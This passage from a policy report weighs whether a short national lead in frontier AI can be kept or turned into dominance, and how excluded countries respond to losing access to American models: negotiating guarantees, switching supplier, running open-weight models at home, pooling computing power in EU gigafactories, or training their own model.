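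But a country with a new weapon design still has to build the weapon. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. Making, testing and installing sensors that could track submarines across an ocean would probably also take much longer than four months. During that time the rival would get its own AI to the same level and could start on countermeasures.

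Proponents reply that AI would also speed up construction, and that robots could build more robots. This may be true eventually, but the first robot factories would still depend on existing mines, power stations and machine tools. Hacking is a more plausible exception, since software needs no factory. But an attack that disabled a rival's nuclear forces would have to work almost everywhere at once, and the attacker could hardly test it in advance. Pruet and colleagues also say there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, so a factor of ten is an example rather than a forecast.

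### Whether rivals would wait

The stronger the argument that a lead in AI will become permanent dominance, the more reason a country that is behind has to sabotage the leader before that happens. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If AI improves gradually, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a sudden jump would give the leader a decisive advantage, attacking the leader's AI programme may look like the smaller loss.

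A rival could hold the leader back with threats alone. If it has nuclear weapons and can still retaliate, it can demand that the leader slow down or share its systems, and the leader can't safely assume it is bluffing. The leader therefore has to get through a dangerous period in which rivals know its lead could become permanent and can still act to prevent that.

The leader may be able to shorten that period by hiding its progress. Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made inside a small data centre may be almost impossible for an adversary to see. But secrecy doesn't reliably prevent an attack, because a rival that can't see how far the leader has got may assume the worst.

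### Spending a lead on safety

The leader may also choose to use up some of its lead on making its AI safe. Amadori and colleagues point out that the four-step argument assumes the leader can control the AI it builds. If it can't, being first is not an advantage to anyone, so time spent on safety could be worth more than time spent moving further ahead.

Anthropic made a small version of this choice in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably do what its developers intend). If all progress had stopped for six weeks, the delay would have used up about a third of a four-month lead.

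The actual loss seems to be much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 2% of a four-month lead. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which probably explains much of the difference, and other American companies have not stopped their own training. If the estimate is right, the delay also gives the world very little extra time to prepare for those capabilities, though Anthropic still gets six weeks to work on that model's safety.

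Longer waits would reduce a lead more. Amodei has proposed a legal requirement that American developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Human researchers and older models could keep working during that time, so the country would lose less than 60 to 90 days of progress. If research stopped completely and a rival never waited, two 60-day waits would use up a four-month lead, and one 90-day wait would use up about three months of it.

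## How excluded states respond, and what exclusion costs the leader

A leader shortens its lead by waiting, and may also shorten it by excluding others, which gives them a reason to catch up faster. In Commey's baseline, an adversary needs an average of 12.6 months to get a substitute for a withheld model. If exclusion makes the adversary try harder and it obtains substitutes at a rate half again as high, the average wait falls to 8.4 months. Some of that effort also carries over to the next model, since a ministry that buys computers to replace one American model can use them again when it loses access to another.

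### Control of a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a state gains power by controlling the hub of a network that others depend on. As Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the theory, the state can cut adversaries off (the chokepoint effect) or watch the traffic that passes through (the panopticon effect). Farrell and Newman's examples were internet infrastructure and the payment messages banks send each other. In frontier AI, the hub is a handful of models and the cloud services that run them.

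Cutting off foreign users' access to AI models (the chokepoint) can weaken the leader's ability to gather information from them (the panopticon). American authorities may be able to see source code that a foreign bank runs through an American-hosted model, but they lose that access if the bank is cut off and switches to a model on its own computers.

Woodward and Rogoyski use this theory to predict that coercion drives customers away, and that repeated coercion drives them away faster. The prediction doesn't cover how long this takes, which depends largely on how hard it is to build a substitute.

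### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

Satellite navigation is the closest precedent. GPS receivers work out their position from the signals of satellites that the US military runs. Until May 2000, the US government deliberately degraded the civilian signal, which could cause errors of about 100 metres, while its own forces used a more accurate signal. After that, the government could still deny the service in a crisis.

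According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the possibility that the United States might switch off GPS was enough to make other countries want their own systems. Europe paid for Galileo, China developed BeiDou, and Russia restored its Soviet-era system, GLONASS. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars.

The replacements took a long time. GPS became fully operational in 1995, Galileo began its first services in December 2016, and China completed BeiDou's worldwide network in 2020. The United States therefore had about two decades in which neither Europe nor China had a global system of its own.

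The United States kept most of the benefits of GPS. Its forces still have the system, and phones around the world still use it, usually together with the newer ones. But the United States can no longer leave its rivals without satellite navigation, since a Chinese missile can now steer by BeiDou. It also lost some influence over its allies, because a European airline or power grid can fall back on Galileo.

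Europe wanted work for its space industry as well as protection against denial, but the case shows that friendly relations don't remove the wish for a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access are even less credible for AI, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. Revenue from foreign customers gives these companies a reason to keep serving them, but in June 2026 the government overrode that commercial interest with one letter.

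### Negotiating access or changing supplier

An excluded state can respond in several ways, at very different costs. The cost estimates below come mainly from Woodward and Rogoyski and from the European Commission.

| Reply | Rough cost | Delay | Who could still interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate guaranteed access | Political concessions | Months | US government, developer |
| Switch to another American supplier | The supplier's price | About five weeks in 2026 | US government, new supplier |
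| Run open-weight models at home | $10 million to a few hundred million | Months behind the leading models | Nobody, once the weights are stored |
| Pool regional computing power | At least €4 billion to €5 billion a site | More than two years | Governments that control chip exports |
| Train a frontier model | Hundreds of billions of euros for the EU | Years, with no certainty of success | Governments that control chip exports |

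The EU is trying to negotiate. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a week after Washington lifted its export controls, promised a "blueprint" by the end of the year. It will set out which European organisations should get restricted models and what the EU should do if a developer or foreign government withdraws one. The Commission may also use joint procurement to buy access for several countries together. But the blueprint is only guidance and places no new duties on developers.

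The EU has some legal power. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. In May a Commission spokesperson said it would use these powers to get access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That would let officials study the model's risks, but a Frankfurt bank still couldn't use it to repair its software. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, but that is a weak threat when Europeans are already complaining that they can't get Mythos.

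Woodward and Rogoyski recommend asking for guarantees like those countries seek for energy supplies, including published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Countries may have to make concessions to get such guarantees. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Guarantees can also be short-lived. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave 18 close allies preferential treatment in a new system of AI export controls, but the Trump administration rescinded the system that May, before its main obligations took effect.

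An American law would last longer than an administration's promise. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before an emergency order, and make such orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. Foreign customers would at least know the rules. But the government lifted the June order in less than 30 days, so the time limit alone would not have shortened it.

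Changing supplier was much faster. On 11 May, 34 days after Anthropic launched Glasswing, OpenAI offered Europe access to its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The offer covered businesses, governments, cyber security authorities and EU bodies, Quartz reported, although the preview was only for vetted security teams. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, made the offer in a letter to the Commission and EU member states. The Commission said its talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage".

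TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* names the Spanish bank BBVA and the telecoms companies Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica as existing users of the ordinary GPT-5.5. At least one large European bank therefore had a substitute for most work, though GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos at writing exploits. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says the company has since worked with EU and national cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It gives no numbers, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in winning customers that Anthropic wasn't serving.

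A second American supplier protects a country against one company's decision, but not against American policy. The administration limited the 26 June preview of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 approved companies. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restriction after testing. OpenAI's European customers could still use GPT-5.5 in the meantime, so the restriction did them little harm. But it began only 46 days after OpenAI's offer, which shows that they had gained little independence by switching.

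### Running open-weight models at home

Once a country has downloaded a model and can run it on its own machines, no foreign government can withdraw it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the computing needed for a government's sensitive work would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

The weights can't be used without computers powerful enough to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion for 100,000 chips, 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A large bank could easily afford that, but a government with thousands of users would need to run many copies at once.

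Some countries already rely on this approach. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, list Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2-Think, both built on Alibaba's Qwen. Europe also has its own supplier, the French company Mistral, which released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported. A bank that can't or won't run a Chinese model could use Large 4 instead, although it is probably weaker. Three months before the release, McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, wrote that Mistral hadn't kept pace with its American and Chinese rivals.

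American policy could limit even this option. Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, according to reports in July. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and other companies signed a statement defending open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a download site can close as easily as a hosted service. They also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers and to test regularly that they can switch to an open-weight model.

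The US government follows similar advice. In a June memorandum, the president told national-security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a country that leads in AI can still be cut off by one of its own companies.

### Pooling computing power

On 30 July the EU invited bids to build as many as seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres that several countries would support together. The Commission wants €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors, but most of this isn't guaranteed. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the only firm EU commitment is about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Any further EU money depends on the next long-term budget.

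The plan is for seven European sites, four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. That would more than double the EU's current computing power. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that a single American complex, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000 chips, so when all seven European sites are running, they may together match what one American company had in 2026.

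The project is also running late. The EU moved the bidding deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). EuroHPC JU's official page, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), now also lists a deadline of 4 February 2027. The extensions suggest that bidders needed more time. The lack of bids weeks before the deadline doesn't prove a lack of interest, since companies often bid at the last moment.

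Agence Europe reported that sites must start operating within 18 months of the contract signing. A consortium that signed in April 2027 would have until October 2028, 28 months after the June shutdown. The first phase requires only about 25,000 chips, as many as Europe's most powerful AI data centre has now.

European sites would still depend on foreign chips. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a Commission presentation (Ceccarelli, 2026), puts the EU's dependence on non-EU AI technology at about 100%. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. Dependence on foreign chips is a less urgent problem than dependence on a hosted model. If Washington stopped chip exports, Europe couldn't expand or replace its machines, but those already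 installed would keep working, probably for years.

### Training a frontier model

The most expensive response for excluded states is to train their own frontier model. The European Commission says this would take hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. The Commission has already given computing time to a consortium building an open-source model in all 24 EU languages, and it is working with France and Germany on a joint research effort. It says these first steps fall well short of what is needed.

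Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on track to build an independent frontier model. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much.

A determined state can match an older model at a fraction of the original cost, because better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. After two years, it would need only an eighth as much computing. The resulting model may be good enough for sorting security alerts or reviewing code, but it wouldn't be enough to keep up with an attacker who has the newest model.

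China is the exception because it already trains models close to the frontier. American restrictions can delay it, but it can have a strong model without American permission. American officials have the least reason to fear the countries that are least able to respond to exclusion.

### What exclusion costs the leader

The leader's most direct cost is lost sales. Suppose an American developer earns $10 billion a year abroad from a model. Withdrawing it for 19 days costs about $520 million. If 5% of those foreign customers then lose trust and leave permanently, the developer loses another $500 million a year, which adds up to more than the cost of the shutdown in just over a year.

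Graylin and Rosenwasser think the loss of trust will be hard to repair. They point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and promoted it as a model anyone could download and run. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". These releases show that competitors saw a chance to win customers, but not that the order caused the releases. Z.ai must have started training GLM-5.2 before the order.

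Graylin and Rosenwasser also report growing use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. These models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among OpenRouter's top models in 2026. The report came out on 1 July, so almost all of the increase must have come before the June order. OpenRouter's customers can also choose among models more freely than a bank with a long contract. The figures show that many developers find Chinese models good enough or cheap enough to use, which makes it easier for customers to leave after a shutdown, but they don't measure how many left.

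Exclusion also weakens allies' defences. The June ban covered cyber defenders from international partners, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. Many close allies were already relying on Mythos, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls hindered defenders without deterring attackers, who could use Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

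Some of this harm also reaches the United States. American banks depend on payments from foreign banks, and American companies run software that foreigners help repair. If a German engineer loses access to Mythos while checking an open-source program, the engineer may miss flaws that also put American users at risk.

The June order also directly affected American laboratories, because it covered their foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. Anthropic's foreign employees regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, so the order probably did little lasting damage to research. But a longer or repeated ban could persuade some foreign employees to work elsewhere.

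### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction can accept all these losses and still think the lead is worth more. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration wanted American intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments could use the model. A few weeks' warning that prevented one major attack on the power grid could easily be worth more than a few hundred million dollars in lost sales. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model like Mythos could give an attacker real advantages if its safeguards failed.

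Officials may also have feared that China would copy the model. Tech Policy Press, a news site, describes a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That report relies on a single source, but the general concern is reasonable. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few, according to an Anthropic report that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The group used ordinary commercial accounts despite Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers.

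This argument supports restricting dangerous abilities better than it supports excluding all foreigners. Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese firms, so nearly all the lost foreign sales came from other countries. A Chinese spy could pose as a Dutch customer, but also as an American one. Checking each organisation, as Anthropic did for Mythos, addresses that risk and harms allies less, but it is slow and cannot work for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

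Restricting access can still be useful when substitutes exist. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even controls that eventually fail can do real harm to an excluded state for months or years. The United States kept its power to deny other states a global satellite navigation service for about two decades, even though they had a strong motive to replace it. That power would last much less time in frontier AI because the best open-weight models are only months behind.

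That could change if China stopped publishing its models' weights. Beijing could restrict future models to keep an advantage, as Washington did, or Chinese companies could find selling access more profitable. Governments that had stored earlier weights could keep using them, but if the frontier advanced at its usual pace, those models would fall another 14 points behind on Epoch AI's index each year. Countries without a frontier developer would then depend on permission from Washington or Beijing, or on weaker models such as Mistral's. An American restriction would leave them behind for much longer than it did in 2026.
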